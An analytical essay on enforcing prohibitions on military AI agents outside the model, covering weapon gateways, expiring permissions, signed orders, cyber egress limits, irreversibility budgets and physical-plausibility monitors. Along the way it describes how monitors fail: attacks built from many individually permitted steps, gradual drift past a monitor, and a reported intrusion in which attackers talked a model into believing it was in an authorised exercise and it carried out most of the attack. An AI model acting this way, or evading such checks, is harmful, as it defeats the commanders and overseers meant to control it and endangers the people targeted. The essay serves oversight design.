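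They also differ in their priorities. The agencies tell organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency until security practices mature, whereas Michael said "speed defines victory in the AI era" when the department launched its strategy in January.

The department says Agent Network will undergo rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight, will meet American legal and ethical obligations, and keeps "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". By its account, agents search and sort information, and a commander makes the risky decision. This reasonably addresses the fear of an agent launching a strike. It addresses access less well, because the guidance also warns against giving agents broad read access to sensitive systems, and the department has not said how narrow each agent's access is.

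It also relies heavily on the commander. When agents send a commander an option within seconds, they have already left out whatever they judged irrelevant, and a commander who sees only the result has little basis for rejecting it. The crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had the authority to refuse but lacked the information. Maven lets analysts look at the images behind a detection, which should help if they have time.

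Outsiders can't yet judge how well this works. In July, Senator Warren's office (2026) published a letter to the department, objecting that the department was not telling Congress or the public how it uses the commercial models on its classified networks. The department has published no test results for Agent Network and no description of what its software would block if an agent tried to send an order.

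## Where in a command network can a prohibition be enforced?

How much a mechanism outside the model could block in a system such as Agent Network or Maven depends on the agent's job. A mechanism can stop a launcher from firing by withholding the signal it needs. A misleading intelligence summary needs no such signal, because it causes harm when somebody reads and believes it.

The table applies the four conditions for enforcement to six jobs in a command network, ordered from the most enforceable to the least. The entries are judgements about what a careful designer could build, because little is public about the controls on real military agents.

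| Job | Coverage | Recognisable act | Separation from the agent | Tolerable refusal | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a weapon through one gateway | Good | Yes | Good | Not under attack | **Enforceable**, except in self-defence |
| Moving data between classification levels | Good | By label, not by meaning | Good, if no model sets the labels | Usually | **Enforceable**, but blocks much harmless material |
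| Sending an order under a commander's authority | Good only if units reject unsigned orders | The signature, not the quality of the order | Good, if the agent cannot use the key | Usually | **Enforceable** for who approved the order |
| Using cyber tools | Good only on the military's own network | Destinations, but rarely effects | Difficult | Usually, in attack | **Partly enforceable** |
| Nominating or ranking targets | Good for the list itself | Only a few kinds of error | Does not help with errors | Usually | **Mostly unenforceable** |
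| Summarising intelligence | No forbidden call to check | No | Does not help with errors | Usually | **Unenforceable**, except for access |

### Releasing a weapon through a single gateway

Suppose a battery's launchers fire only on a signal from one gateway, a small device between the fire-control software and the launchers. The gateway can easily distinguish a request to fire from other messages, and it passes on such a request only if it holds a valid permission from higher command. If the agent cannot issue permissions or change the gateway's settings, the gateway can enforce a prohibition on firing whatever the agent does.

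A gateway can enforce a prohibition only while no firing command can reach the weapons by another route. A maintenance panel that can also fire the launchers would need the same check, and a swarm of armed drones would need a gateway in every drone.

A real gateway would check several things, such as who gave permission, where the target is and whether the sensors are working. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), a paper on controlling high-risk agents, argues against combining such checks into a single score, because a high value on one could offset a failure on another. A near-certain identification of the target might then make up for a missing order. Under the paper's rule, an action runs only if every check passes:

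permit = g₁ ∧ g₂ ∧ … ∧ gₙ

Each check g is either true or false, and a single false result blocks the action. Even after a human reviewer approves the action, the system runs the checks again, using the evidence fixed for that decision and the policy in force at the time.

The gateway can also enforce a two-person rule. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes that, for chosen types of attack, each designated officer should have a separately run control system that contributes part of a credential. The weapon can be used only when enough parts arrive, so one compromised component cannot authorise force.

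### A hold order enforced by expiring permissions

This example and its numbers are invented. Headquarters sends the gateway signed permissions to fire, each valid for L minutes, and renews them continuously. While the link works, the gateway always has a permission with about L minutes left. To impose a weapons hold, headquarters cancels the permission and stops sending new ones, and the gateway closes at once.

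Suppose the link fails for D minutes, where D is longer than L, and a commander orders a hold during the outage. Neither the cancellation nor any renewal can get through, so the last permission expires L minutes after the link failed, and the hold takes effect within L minutes of the order. If permissions never expired, the hold would not take effect until the link returned.

The drawback is that the gateway closes whether or not anybody has ordered a hold. After the first L minutes, it refuses every request to fire for the rest of the outage, including those that headquarters would have authorised:

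time for which authorised fire is refused = D − L

| Permission lasts (L) | Longest wait before a hold takes effect | Authorised fire refused in a 20-minute outage (D = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 1 minute | 1 minute | 19 minutes |

Because the two figures always add up to D, shortening permissions from five minutes to one can make a hold take effect up to four minutes sooner, but it disarms the battery for four minutes longer. It also means that a three-minute loss of signal, which has no effect under five-minute permissions, closes the gateway for two minutes.

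The designer chooses L, but an enemy can control D by jamming the link. Short permissions suit places where a wrong shot is more dangerous than a failure to fire, such as airspace full of civilian aircraft, while long ones suit a unit that expects a missile attack. Choosing L is therefore a form of the always/never problem. Headquarters can change L as the danger changes, but only while the link works. The gateway also needs a clock that neither the agent nor a jammer can turn back, or an old permission could stay valid indefinitely.

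Weapons hold allows a unit to defend itself, and headquarters may be out of reach, so someone at the battery must be able to open the gateway. In this example, only the battery commander, or a crew member the commander has named in advance, may invoke self-defence. That person turns a key switch wired directly to the gateway, which then allows fire at one target for 30 seconds and records who turned the key. The agent has no access to the switch, so it cannot open the gateway by reporting an attack.

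With the switch in place, the D − L minutes of refusal mostly affect firing to defend others, such as shooting at an aircraft heading for a nearby town, depending on how the rules define self-defence. But the switch does not give the crew better information. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 believed it was under attack and would presumably have used the switch. A crew therefore also needs a sensor or a radio report that does not come through the agent.

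The same exception would weaken a legal minimum for decision time. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the requirement, and it would not apply to time-critical defence. Five seconds may be enough to cancel an obvious mistake, but the Patriot crew had about a minute and still made the wrong decision.

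### Getting a permission back

When the link returns, the system needs a rule for when to reopen the gateway. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, examines this problem in an essay that West Point's Modern War Institute published in August 2026. He calls the set of actions that a weapon's software may carry out without fresh human input its permission state. His example is a loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds a target. Jamming cuts its data link and degrades its navigation, so it correctly loses permission to attack. Then one clean position update arrives and the link flickers back. If permission returns as soon as one reading improves, the weapon may attack on evidence that is still poor. An enemy could also switch a jammer on and off to influence when the weapon may fire.

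Oktenli proposes that a weapon should lose permissions immediately but regain them slowly. To regain one, it would need good evidence that persists, confirmation from an independent source, new input from an operator, or some combination of these. He would also tie each permission to the evidence behind it, so that a change in the target's track or the software before firing cancels it. He doesn't set one recovery rule for all weapons, because a short-range defence against a mass attack needs a different rule from a munition near civilians.

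If the gateway in the example reopens only after the link has stayed up for R minutes, it refuses authorised fire for R minutes longer, or D − L + R minutes in total. With L at 5, D at 20 and R at 2, the total is 17 minutes. A jammer that interrupts the link at least once every R minutes could keep the gateway closed indefinitely.

Oktenli answers a version of this objection, that an enemy could create a safe area by jamming continuously. He replies that keeping a weapon's full permissions does not defeat the jamming and only lets the weapon act on uncertain evidence. A better-designed weapon would lose only the permissions whose evidence had failed, and could still navigate, track targets, relay data or return to a designated area. This answer works well for a reconnaissance drone but less well for an air-defence battery, which gains little from tracking a missile it is not permitted to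 fire at.

Existing US policy covers part of the proposal. According to Oktenli, Directive 3000.09 requires an autonomous weapon to end an engagement or get further input from an operator if it can't complete the engagement within its limits of time, area and conditions. Testing procedures also call for testing such systems under electronic attack, but they don't yet make the permission state over time a standard measurement. His essay is an opinion piece and reports no tests of its own.

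*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes working software for a similar idea. The software gives an agent's current authority a version number that changes whenever the authority does. In the paper's example, a trading agent gets approval for an order under version 41, and the order waits in a queue. Before it runs, new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit, and the version number changes to 42. The check at the point of execution then rejects the old order, even though somebody had properly approved it. A weapons gateway would need the same check at the moment of launch, because a request to fire can also wait in a queue. The software passed its tests, but they covered only simulated trading.

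Blycha and colleagues propose putting the limits on dedicated hardware. A planner writes a mission order in the usual format and pairs chosen paragraphs with exact rules that state a condition and what it permits or forbids. A chip inside the vehicle checks each manoeuvre against these rules, with or without a link to headquarters. Their example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in mountains where the link will probably drop. While out of contact, the drone may act only within the limits set in the plan. If headquarters has revoked the mission in the meantime, the drone receives the revocation when the link returns, and the chip stops the drone.

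The mission limits therefore serve the same purpose as L, and choosing them involves the same compromise. A separate chip makes it harder for an agent to change its own rules. But a rule about where the drone may fly still depends on reliable position data, and an enemy can falsify satellite navigation signals. Blycha and colleagues leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper and list testing among their open questions.

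### Moving data between classification levels

Militaries generally keep networks of different classification apart and connect them at a few guarded points, where a device inspects each transfer. This covers transfers well unless somebody carries files across by hand or connects one agent to both networks. The device can check a file's label and destination, so it can block a file marked secret from going to an unclassified network. Blocking a file is usually tolerable because a person can review and release it later, although people can die if a warning is delayed.

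Aljumaily and colleagues provide some evidence that this kind of rule works. Their task-bound monitor restricts where confidential data may go. In simulation, it stopped every attempt by a fully compromised model to send such data out. Weaker checks would have let more of the attacks through. Of 33 effective attack variants, a list of permitted tools would have admitted 27, simple checks on arguments 18, thorough checks six and the task-bound monitor one. They did not test covert channels, in which a program hides secrets inside ordinary-looking messages.

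Agents make labels less reliable because they rewrite what they read. If an agent restates a secret report's main finding in new words, the new text has no label, and no fixed rule can determine whether it gives the secret away. A safe rule treats everything the agent writes after reading secret material as secret until an authorised person releases it. Blycha and colleagues' design would have a similar effect because it registers each version of a file with its permitted recipients and a digest, a short code computed from the contents. A rewritten version has a different digest, so the check would refuse it until somebody registered it.

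Both rules would block many harmless messages, and the people who have to release them may start approving them out of habit. If a language model assigns the labels instead, or decides what allies may receive, the device will enforce that model's mistakes.

### Sending an order under a commander's authority

A unit obeys an order because of who sent it, so the natural check is a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. If the commander's key is on a device the agent cannot use, and every unit rejects unsigned orders, the agent can draft an order but not issue one. The weakness is that people also act on unsigned telephone calls, chat messages and shared lists, so a convincing chat message from an agent might have the effect of an order.

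Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, call the general requirement non-self-execution, meaning that a model's output can never directly trigger an attack or another serious action. In their design, models produce structured proposals, not executable commands. State-owned software checks each proposal against its rules, people review it at set points, and only authorised people or institutions can turn it into a decision.

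After the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, Wei and Shu mainly wanted a state to be able to replace a supplier's model without losing control of its own rules. They describe their argument as conceptual and keep the internal methods secret, so outsiders can assess the principle but not whether an implementation works.

A signature shows who approved an order, but not whether that person read it carefully. Siegel's *The Army Builds an AI-Enabled “Drone Contact” Layer for Combat* describes an exercise in which language models helped a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division finish its orders about 72 hours early. The brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, said the models were helpful for analysing a mission but poor at developing courses of action, which still needed a skilled staff. If agents produce more orders than commanders can read, commanders could end up signing orders they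 haven't read carefully.

Delegation adds another difficulty, because a commander might give an agent limited authority that the agent then divides among other agents. Blycha and colleagues propose that the authority shrink at each step and that a single revocation reach every agent further down the chain. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other information over time, found that only 72 of 435 works dealt with authority. It also found that researchers had largely not addressed how to revoke authority that an agent has partly passed on.

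### Using cyber tools

A military can control which addresses its cyber agents connect to, but little else. If all their traffic leaves through one gateway, the gateway can block any address that is not on an approved list. But two services may share an address, so permission to reach an enemy headquarters might also allow an agent to reach a hospital. The same network scan can be used to prepare for either a repair or an attack. And once an agent has installed a program on an enemy's computer, any further check would have to run on a machine the military does not control.

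A model's own restraint is not a reliable substitute for a check outside the model. In a June 2026 essay, also for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli describes an intrusion that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. State-linked attackers convinced a model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise, and the model then carried out most of the attack on about 30 organisations. Oktenli concludes that the binding check belongs outside the model, where an attacker can't get past it by persuasion.

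Expiring permissions would help with an agent that rarely reports back, such as those planned for the US Army's ECHOTRIBBLE. The agent would have to stop when its permission expired, even if no recall order could reach it. But if the agent runs on enemy equipment, so does the timer, and the agent or the equipment's owner might remove it. The military can therefore only partly enforce prohibitions on cyber tools. It can limit where an attack starts and which credentials it uses, but has much less control over where it spreads.

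### When permitted steps add up

A monitor that checks each call separately can allow every step of a harmful plan. Suppose three radar stations with overlapping coverage watch a border. Switching off any one for maintenance is harmless, but switching off all three leaves the border unwatched. An agent with permission to switch off a station could switch off all three in three permitted calls.

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes an irreversibility budget for military agents. Each tool call a gets a score ι(a) between 0 and 1 according to how hard it is to undo, and the scores add up:

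I(t) = ι(a₁) + ι(a₂) + … + ι(aₜ)

When the total reaches the commander's limit, B, the agent must pause until a person authorises it to continue. It must also show in advance which calls it plans to make and how much of the budget they would use.

Read literally, the formula counts a call only after it has happened, so the last call can take the total past the limit. A monitor outside the agent can avoid this by adding the next score before it allows the call:

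allow a only if I(t) + ι(a) ≤ B

A monitor can enforce this rule because the rule depends only on past calls and the one the agent is attempting. The scores are harder to get right. In the radar example, if each shutdown scores 0.1, shutting down all three stations uses only 0.3 of a budget of 5. Adding the scores ignores how the stations depend on one another. A rule about the result, such as "at least two stations must stay on", would block the second shutdown. But somebody has to think of that rule in advance, whereas a budget gives some protection against combinations nobody considered.

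Groups of agents need a shared limit. Sahoo's invented scenario has eight surveillance drones, each with a budget of 5, and a budget of 25 for the whole group. While the drones are in contact, a central count can stop them at 25. If they lose contact with one another, no drone has the total, and together they could use 40, exceeding the limit by 15. To guarantee the limit during an outage, the commander would have to give each drone no more than 25 ÷ 8, or about 3.1, in advance. Some drones might then run out while others had plenty left. Nobody has yet shown how to assign the scores reliably in a real operation.

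### Ranking targets and summarising intelligence

An agent that ranks targets or summarises intelligence can do serious harm without making a forbidden call. For example, two summaries could differ only in whether they identify a building as a barracks or a school. The agent would use the same tool, read the same files and send either summary to the same officer, so a monitor that checks only those things must allow both or refuse both. To refuse only the false one, the monitor would need to establish what the building is, which the officer asked the agent to help determine.

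Aljumaily and colleagues similarly concluded that more checks on arguments could not reduce the false reports that passed their strictest monitor. In simulation, average harm from a compromised model fell from 0.69 to 0.26 on their ten-point scale when a person reviewed the agent's permitted writing after the agent had read any untrusted text. That result depends on assumptions about how well the reviewer works, and a military reviewer would also need access to the original intelligence.

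Prohibitions are slightly easier to enforce on ranking than on summarising because a target list has a fixed structure. Software can stop an agent from marking its own nominations as approved. It can also reject any location on a list of protected sites such as hospitals, if the list is current and the coordinates are correct. Neither check shows whether the top-ranked target is military or whether the agent has left out a better option.

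Omissions are especially hard for a person to correct. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay for the US National Defense University, says that early AI tools for intelligence and surveillance have already narrowed the options people consider before any human review begins. Annett and Giordano give no figures, but the effect is plausible, since an officer who receives three options may not think to ask about a fourth. They propose mandatory human checkpoints, model outputs that people can inspect, and decision logs that investigators can audit. These measures would help people find mistakes but wouldn't block a false statement.

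Errors in these two jobs can also get past the stronger controls on the other jobs. If a commander believes a false summary and signs a strike order, the signature is genuine and the permission is valid. The weapons gateway would not stop the strike, because its hard enforcement prevents only unauthorised ones.

### Testing requests against physical limits

A monitor can use physics to detect errors in a few kinds of claim. *ConfGuard* applies this to agents that schedule maintenance for machinery, where an attacker might tamper with sensor readings or plant false text in a manual. A machine's estimated remaining life should never rise, and should fall by no more than one cycle for each cycle the machine runs. If an estimate breaks this pattern by more than a set margin, the software refers the case to a person. The software also compares the urgency of the agent's request with the urgency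 that a fixed rule derives from the same sensor data.

The researchers tested the first check on 10,196 stretches of simulated jet-engine data. Without it, a hidden attacker could make a healthy engine appear to need urgent work in 52.9% of stretches and hide a failing engine in 15.1%. The check reduced those shares to 4.6% and zero. It sent 2.7% of untampered cases to a person.

It did much worse against an attacker who moved the estimate over many steps. The margin limits how far an estimate can move in one step, but each accepted estimate becomes part of the history used to judge the next. In a version that used the last five accepted estimates, a persistent attacker could still cause false alarms in 86.8% of cases. This is the problem of accumulation again, and the remedy is to compare each estimate with something the attacker cannot influence. The second check also covers only the urgency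 of a request, so it would not stop an agent from ordering the wrong part if the urgency was correct.

A weapons gateway might use similar limits to reject a target track that jumps several kilometres in an instant. However, the results come from industrial maintenance, and military targets are people who try to behave unpredictably. A physical check probably wouldn't have saved the Tornado either, because it was a real aircraft following a physically possible path, and the error was in identifying it.

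### Do locks cost too much speed?

Many officers and analysts would object that a force with these controls will lose to one without them. Bell told Siegel that an Army system called Strike-AI is designed to cut the time from finding a target to striking it to under a minute. Ziller (2026), in *The Last Mile of Pentagon Reform Runs Through the Brigade*, argues that an attack process measured in seconds cannot depend on procedures that take weeks or months. He was writing about Pentagon processes, but critics could easily make the same argument against weapon locks.

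In his June essay, Oktenli argues that dependable limits allow commanders to use an autonomous system's speed, because they won't confidently send a system into a fight if they can't limit what it may do. He agrees that slowing these systems to human speed would give up an advantage. He would let a system act alone when the stakes are low and the action is reversible, but require a person's approval for a strike near protected civilian sites. If approval didn't arrive within a set time, the system would abort.

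The reply is reasonable, but no evidence about how commanders behave supports it. Military organisations have also put weapons into service with weak limits, as the Patriot shootdowns showed. A better reply is that the checks add little delay. *ConfGuard*'s checks take microseconds, and a gateway would need little longer to verify a signature. The longer delays come from waiting for a person to respond or a broken link to recover. Even ARI's five-second window would add only about 8% to a one-minute process.

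A short delay is acceptable for most of the six jobs. The 101st Airborne saved about three days by preparing orders faster, and taking a few minutes to read and sign them would preserve nearly all of that saving. Commanders can also approve a type of target in advance, for a certain area and a limited time, although the facts may change before the approval expires.

The objection is much stronger for defensive fire, because an incoming missile may leave only seconds to respond and an aborted shot lets it through. A commander expecting such an attack would probably choose long-lasting permissions and a quick self-defence switch, and accept that a hold ordered during an outage might take effect too late.
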